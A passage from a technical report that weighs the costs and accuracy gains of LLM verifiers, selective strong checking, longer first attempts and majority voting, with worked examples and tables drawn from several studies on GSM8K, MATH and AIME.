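The strong verifier looks much more worthwhile if the system can withhold a rejected answer instead of revising it. Of 1,000 drafts, the weak verifier accepts 300 wrong ones and the strong verifier accepts 60. Stopping the other 240 takes an extra 1,800 units, or 7.5 per wrong answer. When wrong answers do serious harm and missing ones are tolerable, a strong verifier can therefore be worth using even if the refiner never fixes anything.

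A higher price doesn't guarantee a stronger verifier. *HALLMARK* (2026) compared tools for spotting invented citations. Opus 4.7, the most expensive language model per citation, had a middling false positive rate, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the cheapest, had the second-lowest. (A "false positive" in that paper seems to be a genuine citation flagged as fake, which this report calls a false negative.) Running models as agents cost two to five times as much without a proportional gain, and one program that calls no language model did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

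It makes more sense to measure candidate verifiers on the problems the system will face. Zhou and colleagues used labelled answers to half of their mathematics problems to compare the balanced accuracy of GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and chose between them at two levels of difficulty. Results on the other half supported their choices. GPT-4o added little on the hardest problems but was worth considering on somewhat easier ones.

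Balanced accuracy gives both error rates equal weight, which suited their experiment, where answers were filtered but not revised. In a refinement loop, the right weights are (1 − *p*)*c* for false positives and *pd* for false negatives. In the example above, a ten-point increase in the false positive rate lowers accuracy by 0.9 points after one revision, compared with 2 points for the same increase in the false negative rate.

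### Why not let the strong model answer?

If the verifier is a stronger model than the generator, it could usually have answered the question itself. In the SCORE experiment, Gemma reached 42.5% on GSM8K with GPT-4 as its verifier, while GPT-4 on its own got about 95% of a sample of the same problems right in Huang and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues were testing what a small model's refiner could do with good verdicts, so this isn't a flaw in their experiment. But anyone who only wants correct answers, and is already paying for GPT-4 to read every problem, would get more of them by having GPT-4 solve the problems.

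The same is true in the worked example if the strong verifier is a model that can solve most of the problems. Suppose it uses 2 units to answer a question, the same as to check an answer, and is right on 80% of the questions the generator gets wrong and 95% of those it gets right. Using it to answer every question would raise accuracy by 46 points, at about 4 units per extra correct answer. Using it as a verifier for a weak refiner added 7.1 points, at 36 units per extra correct answer.

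The strong model could also answer only the questions whose drafts the weak verifier rejects. That would add about 24 points at 3.5 units each, because the strong model would be doing the repairs.

A strong model is worth using as a verifier mainly when checking an answer costs it much less than generating one. The objection that the verifier could answer the question itself is weaker when the verifier can't produce answers, like a test suite or a proof checker, or when the generator is already as good as any model available.

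Zhou and colleagues tested whether checking is in fact cheaper. On 181 mathematics problems, they compared GPT-4o as the generator with GPT-4o as a verifier for the small model Qwen3-4B:

| Generator | Verifier | Accuracy | GPT-4o tokens | Qwen3-4B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 93.8% | 0 | 551 |
| GPT-4o | None | 95.2% | 482 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-4o | 95.4% | 193 | 551 |

Using GPT-4o as the verifier reportedly cuts token use, and so cost, by a factor of 2.5 at equal accuracy, but that figure counts only GPT-4o's tokens. Counting both models, Qwen3-4B with GPT-4o as verifier uses 744 tokens, compared with 482 for GPT-4o alone. The combination therefore saves money only if a Qwen3-4B token costs less than about half as much as a GPT-4o token. That is a safe assumption for a model with 4 billion parameters, but its tokens still add to the cost.

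The counts probably also exclude GPT-4o's input tokens. A verifier's input includes the whole draft as well as the problem, and providers charge for input, usually at a lower rate than for output. If input tokens cost a quarter as much as output tokens, a 551-token draft adds the equivalent of about 138 output tokens to each check, and the factor falls from 2.5 to about 1.5.

Zhou and colleagues drew 64 answers per problem, but the token counts look like averages for one answer and one check. Having GPT-4o judge all 64 would take over 12,000 tokens per problem, far more than it needs to answer once. A real system could avoid most of this by drawing answers one at a time until GPT-4o accepts one. Its accuracy would be nearly the same as the reported accuracy, which is that of a random accepted answer. Since Qwen3-4B is right 94% of the time on these problems, one draw would usually be enough,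 so the figure of 193 tokens is only a little low for such a system.

The bigger problem is that Qwen3-4B had little need for a verifier. GPT-4o's checks raised its accuracy by 1.6 points, using about 12,000 GPT-4o tokens per extra correct answer. Many users would do better to run Qwen3-4B alone. All 181 problems were also of similar difficulty, with the study's 15 models solving them 70% to 80% of the time on average. On harder problems, GPT-4o would reject more correct answers, and its verdicts might be longer. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) found in *When To Solve, When To Verify* that GPT-4o's checks tended to be longer than the solutions it was checking, because it analysed several steps before reaching a verdict. Whether a check uses fewer tokens than an answer evidently depends on how thorough the check is.

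In a more recent experiment from *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), the cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, answered each GSM8K question, and a separate call to Luna rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100. GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger and more expensive model, then answered the questions on which confidence was too low. This system got 97.95% of 1,319 questions right, compared with 97.88% for Sol alone, and cost 2.19 times less. The checks made up about a fifth of the system's cost, and a calculation that ignored them would have put the saving at 2.70 times.

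This is a good result for a self-verifier, but GSM8K is now so easy that Luna makes few mistakes for it to find. The two systems differed by about one answer, and a scoring bug had initially marked ten correct answers wrong because they ended in a unit. The saving also shrinks if the verifier rejects correct answers, as GPT-4.1 sometimes did in Rajput and colleagues' tests.

### Buying a strong check only for doubtful answers

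A system can run a quick check on every answer and use a stronger verifier only when the quick check is inconclusive. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, worked out when this is worthwhile.

In their model, a weak verifier gives each answer a score *w* between 0 and 1. The system accepts the answer, rejects it, or runs a strong check and follows the verdict. They treat the strong verdict as the truth and assume at first that the weak verifier is *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, 80% of the answers that score 0.8 are correct.

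Let a strong check cost 1, accepting a wrong answer cost *A*, and rejecting a correct one cost *B*. For an answer with score *w*, accepting it has an expected cost of *A*(1 − *w*) and rejecting it has an expected cost of *Bw*. The best policy takes the cheapest of the three options, so its average cost per answer is the average of

min{1, *A*(1 − *w*), *Bw*}.

The system should therefore accept answers that score above 1 − 1/*A*, reject those that score below 1/*B*, and run a strong check on the rest. If accepting a wrong answer costs as much as 20 strong checks (*A* = 20) and rejecting a correct one costs as much as 5 (*B* = 5), the system accepts answers above 0.95 and rejects those below 0.2.

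If 1/*A* + 1/*B* is 1 or more, no score falls between the thresholds, so a strong check is never worth running, however unsure the weak verifier is. When the two mistakes cost the same, this happens if each costs no more than two strong checks.

The weak verifier reduces the number of strong checks when its scores are near 0 or 1, a property that Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness. Calibration alone doesn't make it useful. If 40% of answers are correct and it gives every answer a score of 0.4, it is perfectly calibrated, but every answer would need a strong check under the thresholds above.

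Real scores often aren't calibrated, so they also designed a method that learns the thresholds as it goes. The user sets one limit on the share of wrong answers the system accepts without a strong check, and another on the share of correct answers it rejects without one. When a strong check finds a wrong answer, the method raises the acceptance threshold if the answer scored above it, and lowers the threshold slightly if the answer scored below it. It adjusts the rejection threshold in a similar way.

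The method also sends a small random share of the confident cases to the strong verifier. Without these spot checks, it could not detect that it had been accepting wrong answers, which was the problem with Rajput and colleagues' loop.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that both error rates stay near their limits for any sequence of questions, even if later questions depend on earlier verdicts. But the guarantee is loose. With spot checks on 10% of confident cases, the 95% confidence bound on the false acceptance rate is more than 30 percentage points above the limit after 1,000 wrong answers, and about three points above it after 100,000. In their experiments, the error rates settled close to the 15% limit, so the method seems to work much better than the theorem guarantees.

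They tested it on small Sudoku puzzles, with a check on every digit that the model proposed. Stricter limits led to more strong checks and more solved puzzles:

| Strong checks per puzzle | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per extra puzzle solved, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (weak verifier only) | 33.6% | |
| 1.24 | 39.0% | about 23 |
| 2.06 | 42.1% | about 26 |
| 2.87 | 43.1% | about 80 |
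| 5.32 (every digit) | 44.2% | about 220 |

Kiyani and colleagues emphasise that their method nearly matches full checking with 46% fewer strong checks. The last column seems more useful for someone with a budget. The first two strong checks per puzzle bring most of the benefit, and the final point of accuracy takes about nine times as many strong checks as each early point.

Selective checking saved fewer strong checks on the hardest MATH problems, where the weak scores were less decisive. It reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, while checking everything reached 63.5% with 2.8. These are also the problems on which a less demanding substitute for strong verification would be most useful.

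The error limits also apply only to errors measured against the strong verifier's verdicts. Treating those verdicts as the truth may be reasonable if the verifier is a person or a proof checker, but another language model adds its own false positives to those the user agreed to accept.

*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) extends the approach to several weak verifiers with different prices and error rates. Its method runs only one of them on each answer, since running them all would cancel the saving, and learns which one to pick from occasional verdicts by the strong verifier. *BudgetVerify* (2026) chooses between no check, a medium check and an intensive one for questions about financial reports. With each of six generators, including GPT-5.4, choosing case by case gave better accuracy for a given number of tokens than checking every answer at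 the same level.

### A longer first attempt

Checking only selected answers can beat checking every answer and still be a poor use of money. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-4B up to 4,096 tokens to solve each problem. A separate small model then predicted whether a second look was likely to fix the answer. If so, Qwen3-4B devised at least two checks of its answer, such as substituting it back into the equations, and revised the answer if a check failed. They compared this method with always taking a second look and with doubling the token limit on the first attempt.

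These are the results on MATH-500, with the cost per extra correct answer worked out from their token counts:

| Policy | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Extra tokens per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 59.0% | 4,313 | |
| Always verify | 75.5% | 8,125 | about 23,100 |
| Verify selectively | 76.3% | 7,104 | about 16,100 |
| Longer first attempt, no verification | 76.0% | 5,124 | about 4,800 |

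Selective verification used fewer tokens than always verifying and was at least as accurate. It cut the share of problems on which a correct answer became wrong from 2.2% to 1.0%. But the longer first attempt was about as accurate as either and used 28% fewer tokens than selective verification.

In 45% of the first attempts, the model ran out of tokens. Only 12% of those attempts were correct, compared with 98% of the attempts that finished. Almost all of the benefit from verification came from the unfinished attempts, so verification helped mostly by giving the model another chance to finish. Running out of tokens is also easy to detect, and a simple formula based on signs like this chose which answers to verify almost as well as the trained model did.

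On GSM8K, always verifying left accuracy unchanged at 93.4%, because it made as many right answers wrong as it corrected. Selective verification checked only 3% of the answers and reached 94.5%. The longer first attempt also reached 94.5% and used slightly fewer tokens than the short one, apparently because fewer attempts needed an extra call to extract a final answer.

On CommonsenseQA, verifying every answer lowered accuracy by 4.17 points, from 76.49% to 72.32%. Dip and colleagues report no result for selective verification on this test. Verification changed 5.94% of all answers from correct to wrong, so it must have corrected 1.77%. This means the model changed about 7.8% of its correct answers to wrong ones and fixed about 7.5% of its wrong answers. Accuracy fell, even though these rates are nearly equal, because the model started with more than three times as many correct answers as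 wrong ones.

We can learn little about strong verifiers from these experiments, because the same 4-billion-parameter model did both the solving and the checking. But they show that researchers can credit a verifier with a gain that a larger token limit would have produced with less compute.

### More attempts at the same price

Another alternative is to sample several answers and take a majority vote. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) compared this with various methods of self-criticism, planning and debate, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. For each method, Mirzaei counted every generated token, including critiques and verdicts, and worked out how accurate majority voting would be with the same number of tokens.

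None of the 36 comparisons showed a method reliably better than voting, and ten showed one reliably worse. In all ten, the model was judging or rewriting its own answers. Even with the 7B model, three rounds of Self-Refine scored 3.6 points below voting on GSM8K and 6.3 points below on MATH-500. Only two of the ten results remain reliable after a strict correction for 36 comparisons. But voting scored higher in all 18 comparisons that involved self-inspection, which would be unlikely if self-inspection were equally good.

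Counting only generated tokens favored self-inspection, because a model that reviews its work also has to read that work as input. When Mirzaei included input tokens for one such method, in which the model picks the best of eight samples, the method fell further behind on every test with the two smaller models.

Reflexion has the model check its own answer and retries only if the model marks it wrong. The 1.5B model marked every answer correct, so its false positive rate was 100% and it never retried. Reflexion still looked respectable for its cost, because accepting every first answer costs barely more than a single attempt. Accuracy and cost alone would therefore not reveal that the verifier was doing nothing.

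None of Mirzaei's methods used a trained or external verifier, so the results mainly show that small models shouldn't use tokens on unaided self-criticism. Singhi and colleagues tested a better verifier, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B that they trained on examples from GPT-4o to write out its checks. The original model wrote several solutions to each MATH problem, the copy checked each one several times, and the system submitted the solution with the highest average score.

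For the same number of solutions, this beat majority voting, and it could match voting with a quarter as many. The comparison changes once the checks are paid for. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, writing *S* solutions and checking each one *V* times costs

*C* = *S*(1 + λ*V*),

measured in solutions. Their checks could be twice as long as a solution, so a solution with 32 checks cost as much as 65 solutions without any. On this basis, verification needed eight times as much compute as voting to reach the same accuracy. It eventually did 3.8% better than voting could at any budget, but that took 128 times as much compute.

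Singhi and colleagues found that verification became worthwhile only once voting had stopped improving, at around 128 solutions per problem. Beyond that point, the best number of solutions and the best number of checks per solution both grow as powers of the compute budget, and the exponent for solutions is 1.5 to 2 times as large. If checking uses nearly all the compute, a tenfold larger budget should therefore allow about four to five times as many solutions, with a little over twice as many checks on each. Verification was also more useful on hard problems, improving on voting by up to 30% in relative terms. A verifier can pick out a correct answer that the model produces too rarely to win a majority vote.

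Much of this cost comes from having the verifier write out its reasoning. A *discriminative* verifier outputs only a score. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained one with 1.5 billion parameters to score solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model. On the 2025 AIME, scoring 32 solutions added 2% to the cost of writing them, while a leading verifier that wrote out its reasoning added more than 150%.

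On the AIME, submitting the solution that the small verifier scored highest gave 60.8% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for a majority vote. Combining the verifier's scores with the vote gave 69.1%. That is a gain over voting alone of less than one problem out of 30, but the combination also beat voting on the three other tests, by 0.8 to 2.1 points. Because it used only 2% more compute, even a small gain justifies using it.

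With two written checks per solution, the more compute-intensive verifier overtook the combination that used less compute at a budget of about 2.2 × 10^16 operations per problem. That budget is enough for about 34 solutions with the combination's scores, but only eight or nine with two written checks each. Below that budget, having more solutions to choose from helped more than having a better verifier.

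SCORE's self-verifier was also discriminative, so it added little delay, and the refiner ran only when the verifier rejected a draft. The whole loop took 1.3 times as long as a single answer for LLaMA and 1.4 times as long for Gemma, while sampling ten answers and taking a weighted vote took 4.5 times as long. On GSM8K, the loop gained only 0.3 points for LLaMA and 0.4 for Gemma, compared with 7.1 and 3.2 for the vote. Zhang and colleagues present the loop's speed as an advantage of refinement, but per unit of added time, voting gained about twice as many points for LLaMA and about the same number for Gemma.

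They didn't time the loop with GPT-4 as the verifier, the version that brought the large gains. It would have been slower, since GPT-4 writes an explanation with each verdict and sent more than three times as many of LLaMA's drafts for revision as the self-verifier did. Ten samples can also run in parallel if there is spare hardware, whereas the loop has to draft, verify and revise in sequence.
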